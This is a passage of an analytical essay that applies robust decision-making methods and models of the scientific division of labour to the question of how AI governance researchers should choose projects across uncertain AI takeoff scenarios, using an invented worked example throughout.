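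Under the *satisficing rule*, she sets a standard for "good enough" and counts the scenarios in which each project meets it. If the standard is 3, the generic list wins because it meets the standard in all three scenarios, while every other project meets it in two. If the standard is 5, the conditional plan wins because it meets the standard in two scenarios, while the list meets it in none. Someone who thinks generic advice is worth little is unlikely to set the standard at 3.

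So the generic list is clearly the best choice only if "robust" means "least bad in the worst scenario" and she has to choose a single project. Suppose, as before, that a given share of her time produces the same share of a project's value. If she spends 64% of her time on the conditional plan and 36% on institution-building, she achieves at least about 4.5 in every scenario, which is 50% more than the list. The even split between the emergency plan and institution-building also beats the list in every scenario, so whatever her forecast, one of those two projects has a higher expected value than the list.

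Oddly, the regret rule's recommendation can also change when she removes an option she wasn't going to choose. Suppose she learns that someone else has already taken on institution-building and drops it from her list. The best remaining project in a slow takeoff is then the generic list, at 3, so the emergency plan's largest regret drops from 8 to 2 and the conditional plan's from 7 to 5. Under the rule, she should now write the emergency plan. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to a spoiler candidate in an election, and prefer a fixed standard for "good enough" because it avoids the problem. RAND researchers have defended regret on the ground that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish afterwards. That matters to a minister, but it is a weaker reason for someone who only wants to do as much good as possible.

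### Robust Decision Making, step by step

The best-known method for planning under deep uncertainty is *Robust Decision Making* (RDM), which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. It grew out of a dispute at RAND about computer simulations of combat. In 1982, as a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the people who ran the simulations to predict the war. They declined, saying their models offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model that nobody trusted to predict.

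RDM is an answer to that question. In their summary of the method, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast it with using models to describe a best-estimate future. Analysts run the model many times under different assumptions to find out where a plan breaks. In outline, they:

1. agree with the decision-makers on the goals, the options, the uncertain factors and a model that connects them;
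2. run each option through the model in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures;
3. search the results for conditions that the failures have in common;
4. compare the options' strengths and weaknesses under those conditions;
5. design new options that avoid the failures, and test those in turn.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early example, in which Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should combine carbon taxes with subsidies for cleaner technology. They simulated an economy across 1,611 futures and measured each policy's regret in each one. The combination could do better than taxes alone if people had different preferences about technology, and if adoption either made the technology cheaper or helped people learn about it. The researchers also mapped the probabilities that would justify each policy. The combination was preferable if high climate damages and these departures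 from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely. Probabilities therefore entered at the end of the analysis, where decision-makers could judge whether these conditions were likely enough to change their choice.

RDM studies often end by recommending an adaptive plan, which consists of some actions to take now, a few signposts to watch and a prepared response to each. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still describes the aim as finding "robust adaptive strategies". Studies recommend such plans because the third step identifies the conditions that would make a plan fail. The planner could strengthen the plan against those conditions from the start, but that would cost money in every future. Watching for them and responding if they appear costs much less in the futures where they don't, and usually does better across the whole range of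 futures, so long as the warning comes early enough.

So RDM's recommendation is much more like the conditional plan than the generic list. But the proviso about warnings matters a great deal in AI governance, because a company may conceal the evidence that should trigger the plan. If a late warning reduced the conditional plan's value in a fast takeoff from 7 to anything below 4, the plan's largest regret would be above 8, and the emergency plan would be the better choice even under the regret rule.

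An older idea of robustness concerns first steps. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed it in 1972, in a paper that Mogensen and Thorstad treat as the classic source on robustness in operations research. A planner who makes an initial decision rules out some long-run outcomes and keeps others within reach. The robustness of the decision is:

Robustness = acceptable outcomes still within reach ÷ all acceptable outcomes

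Suppose our researcher would be happy to complete any of ten projects. If spending six months on the details of one country's emergency powers would leave her able to complete four of them, that first step scores 0.4. If spending six months on checking from outside what a company's AI is doing would leave her able to complete seven, that step scores 0.7. Steps that keep more options open score higher, and these may be highly specific. But the measure counts every acceptable outcome equally, so an excellent emergency plan adds no more to the score than a passable one.

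### The village and the lake

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared decision rules for a village choosing how much phosphorus pollution to allow into a clear lake. Development brings income and pollution, and above some unknown concentration the lake will turn murky, perhaps irreversibly. The rules were maximizing expected utility, the precautionary principle, and three robust approaches: accepting somewhat worse expected results to depend less on assumptions, doing well enough in many futures, and keeping options open. The three robust approaches led to similar strategies. They concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to the one that maximizes expected utility when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options to choose from.

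A university course exercise, ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), works through the same problem with numbers. The village thinks the threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.9, and its best estimate is about 0.8. It loses 10 units for each year of murky water and gains 1 for each unit of pollution. The optimal strategy for that estimate starts with pollution of 0.31 a year and lets it grow. A cautious strategy starts at 0.01 and keeps a much larger safety margin. The exercise simulates 100 years and discounts later ones.

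| True threshold | Optimal strategy | Cautious strategy | Regret from the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 8 (for being cautious) |
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 | 293 (for trusting the estimate) |

To weigh one regret against the other, the exercise uses the measure of robustness from the paper:

Weighted regret = z × regret if the best estimate is right + (1 − z) × regret in the worst case

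Here z is the village's confidence in its best estimate. When z is 1, the strategies rank as they would under expected utility, and when z is 0, only the worst case counts. With regrets of 8 and 293, the village should choose the optimal strategy only if it is about 97% confident, which is odds of about 37 to 1. Lempert and Collins also used the satisficing rule, counting a regret of 12 or less as good enough. In the exercise, the cautious strategy meets that standard throughout the range, while the optimal one fails it if the true threshold is below 0.6.

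These figures come from the exercise, whose instructor couldn't fully reproduce the original results, found some apparent misprints in the paper, and had to estimate the cautious strategy's settings from a graph. The comparison also treats two extreme thresholds as the only possibilities. The 37 to 1 ratio is therefore only illustrative, but the reasons caution wins by so much are fairly clear. One mistake is about 37 times as bad as the other, and the village can't easily undo the worse one. If both mistakes were equally bad, the village should follow its best estimate whenever it was more than 50% confident in it. With more strategies to choose from, it could also find intermediate ones that do well over a wider range of confidence.

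### The price of robustness

A robust choice usually gives up some performance in the cases the planner thinks most likely. *The Price of Robustness*, a 2004 paper by the operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, studies planning problems in which many figures, such as costs or yields, might be wrong. A plan that would still work if every figure took its worst value at once is very safe but can give much worse results. Their method lets the planner choose how many wrong figures to guard against at once. The price of robustness is how much worse the best achievable result becomes as that number rises.

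The emergency plan has an expected value of 5.1 for our researcher, and its lowest value is 1. If she writes the conditional plan instead, she gives up 0.4 of expected value, or 8%, and raises her lowest value to 2. If she divides her time between the conditional plan and institution-building, as above, she gives up about 0.5 and raises her lowest value to about 4.5. With the generic list, she gives up 2.1, or 41%, and raises it only to 3. In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) define robustness as trading a small decrease in expected performance for a significant improvement in the worst cases. By that definition the list is hardly robust, since she would give up about four times as much expected value as she would by dividing her time, and get less protection.

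Choosing a robust plan doesn't always mean giving up expected value. In the version where the emergency plan backfires, the conditional plan has both the highest expected value and a much better worst case, so no one needs a special decision rule to prefer it.

### Does expected value already cover this?

The obvious objection to all these rules is that expected value already takes bad outcomes into account. A catastrophe has a large negative value, so even a small probability of it counts heavily. Mogensen and Thorstad quote the philosopher John Broome, who grants that the evidence on climate change doesn't determine the probabilities but still tells policymakers to use expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". Greenblatt takes much the same view about AI.

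*The Lake Problem*, an online teaching text, summarises an earlier model in which people who maximise expected utility can cause the lake to collapse periodically if they are uncertain about its threshold. In the course exercise, however, the village's mistake was in its forecast rather than in maximising expected utility. Its estimate of the threshold follows a bell curve centred on 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.138, which gives almost no probability to a threshold as low as 0.3. If only the two extreme thresholds were possible, a village that gave the lower one a 3% probability would have chosen the cautious strategy by maximising expected utility. On this view, the way to correct overconfidence is to widen the forecast.

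People who work on deep uncertainty reply that there may be no forecast to widen. Kunreuther, Heal and colleagues (2012) argue in *Risk Management and Climate Change* that climate studies rarely produce consensus on how likely the outcomes are, so standard methods such as expected utility can't effectively evaluate policies. Mogensen and Thorstad describe the underlying worry that the best policy under one's best-guess probabilities may be poor, or even catastrophic, under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude.

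This reply is stronger for a group than for an individual. If a government's advisers disagree about takeoff speeds, the government has no best guess until someone decides whose forecast to use, and the advisers may find it easier to agree on a plan than on a probability. A researcher choosing her own project can average the forecasts she trusts. The average might be wrong, but her standard for "good enough" might be wrong too.

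#### The dispute about info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed *info-gap theory* as an attempt to make decisions without averaging across scenarios. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, argue that trying to maximise utility may be self-deceptive when the probabilities are unknown. They would first decide what outcome is good enough, then choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Info-gap theory measures that width by how wrong a best estimate could be before an option fell below the standard.

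Applied to the four projects, this method can favor any of three, depending on the expected value the researcher demands. Suppose her probability estimate is the usual 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If she demands 4, the conditional plan is the most robust choice, because it still meets that standard if she has misplaced up to 0.14 of probability in the most damaging way. The limit is 0.10 for the emergency plan and only 0.03 for institution-building, while the generic list never meets the standard. If she demands 5, only the emergency plan qualifies, and an error of 0.01 is enough to disqualify it. If she demands 3, the method favors the generic list, which is worth exactly 3 whatever the probabilities.

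Critics, most persistently the operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich, object that info-gap theory is a worst-case rule applied only to the region around an estimate that its users are not supposed to trust. The ecologist Boettiger (2012), in *robust control uncertainty reading notes*, also observes that the method can be framed as a worst-case rule, and notes the controversy. The example supports the critics' complaint about the estimate. If the researcher starts from the sceptical forecast of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, institution-building is the only project that meets the standard of 4 at all.

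So info-gap theory still requires a best guess, but it is useful for checking a decision made by expected value. If a shift of 0.10 is enough to push an emergency plan below the standard, the plan depends on a very precise forecast, given how widely AI forecasters disagree. The results of such checks vary. Boettiger mentions a paper that lists conservation studies in which the ranking of the options held up under uncertainty, and others in which it didn't.

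#### Probabilities by the back door

Mogensen and Thorstad raise a related problem. If a plan is robust because it does well in *most* futures, someone has to decide how much each future counts, and those weights look very much like probabilities. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged that their measure gives the same answer as treating all outcomes as equally likely and valuing acceptable ones at 1 and the rest at 0.

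In the table, if the standard is 4, the conditional plan and institution-building each meet it in two of the three scenarios. If the researcher splits the fast takeoff into two scenarios, one with international cooperation and one without, the conditional plan meets the standard in three of four. If she splits the slow takeoff instead, institution-building meets it in three of four. Her choice therefore depends on how she divides the scenarios, even though her evidence is the same. The UK Government Office for Science's five scenarios cover only three trajectories of AI progress, so anyone who counts how many of the five a policy meets the standard in will give some trajectories more weight than others without meaning to.

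Some RDM analysts count probability distributions instead of futures. They can count the distributions for which an option is best or those for which it is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the first method to ordinary voting and the second to approval voting. They prefer the second, partly because two similar options don't split the vote. If every possible distribution gets equal weight, the emergency plan has the highest expected value for 49% of them, institution-building for 39% and the conditional plan for 12%. But if an expected value of at least 4 is good enough, the conditional plan qualifies for 73% of them, the emergency plan for 65% and institution-building for 56%.

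Weighting all the distributions equally gives each scenario a probability of one-third. An expected-value maximiser would then choose the emergency plan, which scores 5.3. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that defenders of robustness could object to the averaging. If no single distribution is correct, the weights aren't probabilities of anything, so averaging the distributions would be a mistake. They aren't sure how persuasive this is, and they note that it doesn't help people who count futures, since exactly one future will occur.

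### When the choice is a research project

These methods were made for choices about projects like reservoirs and flood walls. A hydrologist can calculate what a wall would do in a given storm, but no model can calculate what a working paper would achieve in a given AI takeoff. The possible takeoffs are also hard to list. One study that Convergence Analysis reviews describes AI's future with 14 features, which combine into more than 15 million scenarios, and its researchers used expert forecasts to reduce these to four. In *Reasoned Decision Making Without Math?*, Smithson and Ben-Haim (2015) accept that many real problems are too uncertain and complicated for realistic mathematical models, but argue that decision theory can still offer qualitative insights. Our researcher can't get much more than qualitative insights, because the values in her table are guesses.

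A useful habit comes from assumption-based planning, a RAND technique that RDM draws on. Planners write down the assumptions that would make a plan fail if they were wrong, and decide what evidence would show that they are wrong. An emergency plan might assume that officials would hear about an intelligence explosion within weeks, and that they would have legal power to enter a company's offices. Writing these assumptions down takes the researcher an afternoon, and she may find that the second is already false.

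She can also switch projects, whereas a city can't move a dam. If she keeps watching the evidence and is willing to act on it, she gets much of what an adaptive plan offers a government without putting any of it in the paper. She then has less need to choose a topic that suits every scenario.

The other lesson from the lake applies even less well to research. The village should be cautious because one mistake is vastly worse than the other, but most papers can't do that kind of damage. If she writes an emergency plan for a fast takeoff that doesn't happen, her regret is 8, compared with 12 if she builds institutions and the fast takeoff comes.

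*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, a piece from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, asks whether methods like RDM are new standards for what makes a choice right. If they are instead procedures for institutions, a ministry has good reason to use them, since it must justify its choices to people with different forecasts. A researcher choosing a topic doesn't have to justify that choice to all of those people.

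But a government that adopts her recommendations does face something like the village's decision. She can choose to write about a fast takeoff because of its expected value, and then test the plan as RAND would test a reservoir, by looking for futures in which it would do harm. Suppose she finds that emergency powers would cause a backlash if the takeoff were slow, and adds a clause that ends them after a year unless the legislature renews them. If that raised the plan's value in a slow takeoff from −6 to 0, its expected value would rise from 3.0 to 4.8, just above the conditional plan's 4.7.

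## Models of a research field that divides its labour

So far our researcher has chosen her project as if her colleagues' choices were fixed, but they are choosing too, and many of them read the same forecasts. Several people in AI governance have therefore proposed that individuals specialise while someone who can see the whole portfolio hedges across scenarios.

### Specialists who hedge together

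The clearest version of the proposal came from an exchange beneath a forum post. In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, Siméon Campos (2022) was replying to the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had suggested that the right actions are mostly the same whatever the timeline. If AGI arrived before about 2030, Campos expected one of the companies already trying to build it to succeed before national policy could have strong effects, so he favoured working on how those companies govern themselves. If it arrived later, he expected governments to have joined the race and China to be more likely to lead, and he favoured building up the research community, making contact with Chinese researchers and working with national governments.

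A commenter called alexrjl objected that hardly anyone is justified in holding a single timeline rather than a probability distribution over dates. The commenter argued that moving the median by two years changes the probability that AGI will have arrived by any given date by only a few percentage points, so it shouldn't change people's plans very much. The commenter worried most about "plays for variance", meaning risky strategies that might work very well if AI comes soon. In the commenter's view, these strategies appeal only to people who are extremely overconfident about dates, because the gains if AI comes soon don't justify the losses if it comes later.

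Campos agreed that this mattered for the movement as a whole. He expected AI fairly soon, but he wanted funders to hedge against long timelines, for example by paying for AI safety work in China. He thought optimising over a distribution of timelines was too demanding for one person, or even one organisation, and that they would do better to aim at having "solved my part of the problem by 20XX". He also defended some high-variance bets. If a funder wants an organisation to exist and the available founders are good but not ideal, she can wait two years for better ones if timelines are long, but probably not if they are short.

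The arithmetic takes less effort than Campos suggests, since our researcher compared four projects over three scenarios in a few lines. Preparation takes her longer. To write well about a fast takeoff, she has to learn which officials would be in charge and what powers they have, and she can't do this for every future at once. She can use her whole distribution to choose a project and then work as if one date were certain.

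The two are also partly discussing different risks. If a new organisation folds because of its founders, its funder loses some money, and a funder with many grants can afford several such failures. A campaign that causes a backlash harms everyone in the field, including people who prepared for a different scenario. The commenter mentions the *unilateralist's curse*, where any one of several people can take an action alone, so the person who most overestimates its value is the most likely to take it. Specialisation could make this worse, because a field of specialists will probably contain someone who is very confident in each scenario. Specialists therefore have good reason to consult each other before they lobby or campaign, but this is only a weak argument against specialising in research.

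Allan Dafoe made the case for a mixed field before this exchange, in *AI Governance* (2020). He distinguished three ways of thinking about advanced AI: as a superintelligent agent, as an "ecology" of many interacting systems, and as a general purpose technology like electricity. Someone who mainly fears a rapidly self-improving superintelligence should concentrate on the few groups most likely to build it, while someone who expects the risk to be spread over many scenarios also needs antitrust lawyers, economists and experts on nuclear deterrence. Dafoe saw value in all three perspectives and concluded that the field needs "a broad and diverse portfolio". He admitted that this makes priorities harder to set, because it is easier to give most subjects no weight than to decide how much each deserves.

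Dafoe also guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the written answers, such as the researcher's expertise, her reputation and the people she trains. If so, a bet on one scenario is safer than its written answers alone would suggest. Suppose that in the other scenarios the emergency plan's text keeps 18% of its value, as the table implied, and the project's other benefits keep half of theirs. The project as a whole would then keep about 44% of its value. The one-half is invented, and Dafoe's guess dates from a time when the field was much smaller and had more to gain from training people.

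In a 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord addresses the argument to funders, career advisers and movement builders, and asks them to think about the shape of the whole portfolio. He observes that pleas for work on very short timelines are far more common than pleas for work on long ones, and he thinks the community probably underrates projects that need five years or more. He says the ideal portfolio would include some projects that help if timelines turn out to be long.

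Delaney's suggestion that people specialise by position partly answers the question of who should do which job. The invented table shows why people who share a forecast may still choose different work. Suppose a student accepts the probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, but won't finish her training before a fast takeoff is over. Her work would then be worth nothing in that scenario. Her expected value falls to 1.5 for the emergency plan and 2.6 for the conditional plan, but stays at 4.3 for institution-building, which was already worth nothing in a fast takeoff. She should build institutions, and an official who can act next month should write the emergency plan, though they differ only in their circumstances.

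### A hundred researchers and four projects

Suppose that 100 researchers choose among the four projects, and that a project's value grows with the square root of the number of people on it, so that 100 people achieve ten times as much as one. Suppose also that the projects are independent, in the sense that work on one neither adds to nor replaces the value of another. Using the expected values for a single researcher, the field's total is:

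Total = 5.1√a + 4.3√b + 3.0√c + 4.7√d

Here a, b, c and d are the numbers of people on the emergency plan, institution-building, the generic list and the conditional plan. The total is highest when one more researcher would add the same amount to any project. With square-root returns, this happens when the number of people on each project is proportional to the square of its expected value. That puts 34 people on the emergency plan, 29 on the conditional plan, 25 on institution-building and 12 on the generic list.

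| How 100 researchers divide | Fast | Middle | Slow | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the emergency plan | 120 | 30 | 10 | 51 |
| Best split (34, 25, 12, 29) | 118 | 75 | 72 | 87 |
| 25 on each project | 110 | 75 | 75 | 85.5 |

No one in the best split is hedging. If the researchers arrive one at a time and each joins the project to which she would add most, the first writes the emergency plan, adding 5.1. A second person there would add only 2.1, because two people achieve 1.41 times as much as one, so the second arrival writes the conditional plan, adding 4.7. The third builds institutions. The fourth writes the generic list, which is worth 3.0 to a field that doesn't have one, and the fifth joins the emergency plan. Once all 100 have arrived, one more would add about 0.43 to any of the projects. Every researcher has maximised expected value using the same forecast, and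 the field is still well prepared for a slow takeoff.

If all 100 wrote emergency plans instead, the last of them would add about 0.26, whereas she could add 4.3 by building institutions.

The split doesn't have to be exact. Putting 25 people on each project gives 98% of the best total. The field also doesn't have to settle its argument about takeoff speeds first. The 34–25–12–29 split would still achieve about 96% of the best possible total if the earlier hawkish forecast (0.5, 0.4 and 0.1) were correct, and about 94% if the sceptical forecast (0.1, 0.4 and 0.5) were correct. Putting everyone on the emergency plan would achieve about 35% under the sceptical forecast.

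The result depends much more on how quickly returns diminish. Square-root returns diminish quickly, so doubling the number of people on a project multiplies its value by only 1.41. If doubling multiplied the value by 1.87, the best split would put about 61 people on the emergency plan, 27 on the conditional plan, 11 on institution-building and hardly anyone on the generic list. The field would gain only about 5% from this split. People who want most of the field's talent on short timelines may believe that emergency planning could take many more people before returns fall off, but nobody has measured whether it could.

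The projects are also unlikely to be independent. The fast branch of a conditional plan would repeat much of the emergency plan, and the other documents might contain everything on the generic list. In that case the 12 people writing the list would add nothing, and the field should move them to other work, for a total of about 82.

Whether projects succeed or fail together doesn't affect the expected total, but it does affect how much the total varies. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) notes that basic research sometimes has only one right approach, which nobody can identify in advance, so the results of different projects may be negatively correlated. Bets on different scenarios are an extreme case because at most one of the scenarios will occur. This is why the mixed field offers something substantial in all three columns of the table.

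### Whether researchers would divide themselves

In the example, each newcomer knew what everyone before her had chosen and cared about the field's total. Philosophers of science have studied what happens when one of those conditions fails. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. Each chemist is more likely to succeed with crystallography, so they all use it. But only model-building can reveal this molecule's structure, so none of them has found it.

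He then worked out how the community should have divided. In the simpler version of his model, the chance that a method succeeds with n workers is:

Chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited labour, and k measures how quickly the chance of success approaches p as workers join. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. With N workers in all, and p₁ as the value of p for the better method, the number who should use that method is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k, or all N if the formula gives more than N.

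In an invented example, there are 100 chemists, p is 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building, and k is 0.1. If everyone uses crystallography, the community's chance of success is 0.60. If 53 use crystallography and 47 build models, it is 0.89. With seven chemists or fewer, all of them should use crystallography, because each adds more to the chance of success that way than by building models.

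Kitcher's chemists could reach a good division without altruism. Suppose they care only about winning a prize, and each person using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. Crowding lowers each person's chance of winning, so some people switch to the other method. In the numerical example they settle at 68 and 32, and the community's chance of success is less than one percentage point below the best possible. The 100 governance researchers would do even better, reaching exactly the best split, if the people on each project shared its credit equally and each researcher moved to wherever her share was largest. The match is exact because the example assumes square-root returns, and it would not hold in general.

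The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), used the same kind of reasoning to explain why scientists give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. He treats the rule as a way to spread researchers across programmes so as to benefit society as much as possible, and argues that it is especially well suited to this in some situations. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, describe this interpretation as one about programmes that already exist. Such an incentive can move people between established programmes, but it may not draw anyone to a scenario that no one has started on.

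Credit probably does not divide labour in the same way in AI governance. A chemist gets credit when the molecule's structure is known, but a governance researcher would get it when her scenario occurs, which might be in 2040 or never. Until then, her reputation depends on current readers, who are likely to be most interested in whichever scenario is in the news, so she would be rewarded for working on the same scenario as everyone else.

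Kitcher's second version of the model fits institution-building better. In this version, a few workers achieve almost nothing, progress speeds up once a method has a critical mass, and it slows again as the method nears its limit. Suppose that crystallography and model-building each need 40 people to realise their full prospects, and that 100 prize-seekers are all using crystallography. The community has enough people to staff both methods fully, which would raise its chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9. But anyone who switched to model-building alone would cut her own chance of the prize by about 90%, so nobody switches. In this example, a group of 14 would do better by switching together.

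Kitcher's remedy is for a laboratory director to move a whole team to the neglected method. A grant-maker in AI governance can do the same by commissioning a team instead of waiting for applications. Funders who want people to prepare for a slow takeoff may have to do this, because a lone researcher would be right to avoid that work.

Division isn't always best, even for the whole community. Kitcher also considers two rival theories that could overcome their current problems if enough people worked on them. Dividing the community is better than putting everyone on the likelier theory if:

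p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Here q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the two theories, and p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems. The community gains u₁ if everyone has worked on the true theory, loses u₁ if everyone has worked on the false one, and gains a smaller amount, u₂, if it settles the question after dividing its effort. If u₂ is half of u₁ and p is 0.5, the community should divide when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, but not when they are 0.7 and 0.3. People who are nearly sure of a fast takeoff can therefore accept the model and still want everyone to prepare for one.

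In 2016 Erich Kummerfeld and Kevin Zollman identified another reason why researchers left to themselves might divide their work badly. A scientist who tries an unpromising approach bears the risk herself, while everyone benefits from what she learns. Each scientist would therefore prefer that others experiment, and the community takes fewer risks than it should. In AI governance, we would then expect too few people to work on scenarios that most of the field considers unlikely. This gives some support to Campos, who thought the field was too risk-averse.

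### Following, exploring and giving up too soon

In Kitcher's model, chemists know how promising each method is. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) dropped this assumption in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*. They represented a research topic as a landscape of 10,201 patches, each standing for one way of approaching the topic. A patch's height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn there. The landscape is flat except for two hills. The simulated scientists can see only the patches that they or their neighbours have visited.

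One group of simulated scientists ignored everyone else and moved uphill when they could. Ten of them found both summits of the landscape in 95 of 100 simulations, though half the successful runs took more than about 2,500 rounds. Another group, the followers, preferred neighbouring patches that someone had already visited. Ten followers never found both summits, and even 200 found both only 12% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, 400 followers had explored 17% of the hills on average, while 400 independent scientists had explored 24% after only 500 rounds. The followers did worse largely because they kept circling along each other's trails.

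Weisberg and Muldoon also tested mavericks, who avoid approaches that others have taken. They report that mavericks vastly outperform both other groups and help followers achieve more, so a mixture of the two would be ideal in many fields. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson later found errors in Weisberg and Muldoon's reasoning. They argue that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy and that the original paper had not shown a benefit from dividing the labour. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, points out that the original model would do best if every scientist explored, which she attributes to implausible assumptions. In her own model, dividing the labour between people who explore and people who follow does help under certain conditions.

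The original simulations also leave out the time and effort research takes. A simulated scientist can investigate any patch in one round, whereas our researcher needs months to find out whether a line of work on slow takeoffs is worth pursuing. Weisberg and Muldoon warn against drawing quantitative conclusions. Their result about followers is the most relevant here, because a newcomer to AI governance who chooses her topic by reading what is already popular behaves much like a follower.

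Diversity also has to end at some point. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, models scientists who choose between approaches and learn from their own and their colleagues' results. If everyone sees all the evidence at once, an unlucky early run can persuade the whole community to abandon the better approach, and then nobody gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that the community stays divided for longer if the scientists share less information, or if they start with beliefs so extreme that a few bad results don't move them. Either works alone, but with both, the scientists stay divided indefinitely. He concludes that a community needs temporary diversity, which lasts long enough for each approach to get a fair trial. This finding has held up across many models of this kind, though most of their other results depend heavily on the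 details.

### How the division breaks down

People who read the same forecasts tend to choose the same scenario. If all 100 researchers make the calculation for a single researcher without knowing what the others are doing, they will all write the emergency plan, and the field will achieve 51 instead of 87. They could also overcorrect. If everyone hears that the field is betting too heavily on early AI and switches to long timelines, nobody will write the emergency plan.

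They could avoid both mistakes by choosing projects at random. If each of the 100 had a 34% chance of working on the emergency plan, 25% on institution-building, 29% on the conditional plan and 12% on the generic list, the expected total would be about 86.6, within 1% of the best. Few people would choose a career this way, but choosing by skill and position, as Delaney suggests, has a similar effect so long as people's skills and positions are varied. It would fail if the field recruited everyone from the same few programmes.

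Campos and Ord both rely on someone who can see the whole allocation, and nobody seems to have the count that Delaney would like. A funder knows what it has paid for, but much less about what researchers in universities, ministries and AI companies are doing. If a few large funders share a forecast, their grants will reproduce any mistake in it, and researchers who depend on those grants will find it hard to work on other scenarios. A rough count of researchers by scenario would be enough, because the exact numbers matter little in the example. It would only need to show whether any project has nobody, or nearly everybody, working on it.

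Specialists may also keep defending their premise after the evidence has turned against it. Zollman's conditions for permanent disagreement seem quite easy to meet in this field, since people often choose a scenario because they hold strong views about it, and may then talk mainly to others who chose the same one. Suppose new evidence rules out a fast takeoff, and the middle and slow scenarios keep their odds of four to three. The best split would then have only 7 people on the emergency plan, so 27 of the 34 working on it should leave, mostly to build institutions. If nobody moved, the field's next round of work would be worth about 74 instead of 81, a loss of about 9%. If all 100 had been writing emergency plans and refused to stop, their work would be worth about 21.

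As a precaution, researchers can publish the conditions under which their advice expires. Campos advised people who expected AGI before 2030 to avoid warning the general public about its risks, because an alarmed government might decide to build it. He added that this advice held only while governments knew little about AGI, and that once they were discussing it, talking about accidents would probably be a good strategy. Campos and readers who don't share his forecast can both check whether that condition still holds.

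Finally, the plans may not fit together. One researcher's emergency plan might send officials into a company under temporary powers, while another's inspectorate depends on the company's voluntary cooperation. Each could be sensible in its own scenario, but a government that receives both must still decide which scenario it is in and whether using the first plan would ruin the second. The total of 87 is valid only if the projects' values add up, which they won't if officials can't tell which plan to use.

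### What generalists are for

Someone has to combine the specialists' work, and a specialist paid to think about one scenario is badly placed to do it. A generalist can track who is working on what, identify the observations that should move officials from one plan to another, and look for recommendations that would block each other. She can also notice when several plans need the same component, such as a way for outsiders to check what a company's AI is doing, and tell the specialists that it is worth building first.

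In the example, a hundredth specialist adds a little over 0.43 to a total of 87, so a generalist is the better hire if she raises the value of everyone else's work by more than about 0.5%. In a field of ten, one more specialist would add about 5% of the total, so a generalist would have to raise the value of the others' work by more than about 5%. A small field may therefore do better to let its specialists compare notes, and appoint a generalist to connect their work as the field grows. Even then it needs few generalists, because a second one connecting the same work would add much less than the first.

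Dafoe describes another use for breadth. He expects any detailed plan for the international control of AI, written many years ahead, almost certainly to fail. He compares this with the attempts to control nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946, which depended on details such as Soviet espionage, the technicalities of making a bomb and the personalities of a few officials. Nobody could have planned for all of this. He argues that it would have helped to have a range of experts who could adapt what they knew and whom the people in power already trusted. On this view, a generalist's most important work may come after a scenario has started, when she knows which specialists to call and which parts of their plans still apply.

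## Experiments on scenario planning, and publication records of specialists

The arithmetic and the models both rest on the assumptions that a researcher can think through several scenarios and still commit to a specific project, and that specialising makes her better at her work. Researchers have gathered data on both assumptions in fields other than AI, by watching planners and students use scenarios to make decisions and by comparing the publication records of specialists and generalists.

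### A day of freight scenarios

By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies said they used scenario planning, which means judging plans against several descriptions of the future. But in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three earlier experiments on whether it changes what planners decide, all with students. They ran three studies with experts who were advising American transport agencies on real investments for the next 30 years, such as highways, rail lines and ports.

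The experts included company owners, transport executives and government planners. Each filled in a questionnaire a few days before a one-day workshop, then read a description of one scenario. In the morning, groups of 10 to 15 discussed their scenario. Each member divided 100 points among the investments by how useful they would be in that scenario, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. After lunch, everyone heard the results for all three or four scenarios and looked for robust investments, meaning those that were useful in all or most scenarios and wasteful in none. The experts answered the same questionnaire again after the morning session and after the afternoon session.

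The third study measured hedging most directly. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose how to invest in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. Their options ranged from carrying out specific projects, the least flexible, to allocating money to that kind of infrastructure, the most flexible.

| Option | Share of choices before | Share after several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
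| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4 (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

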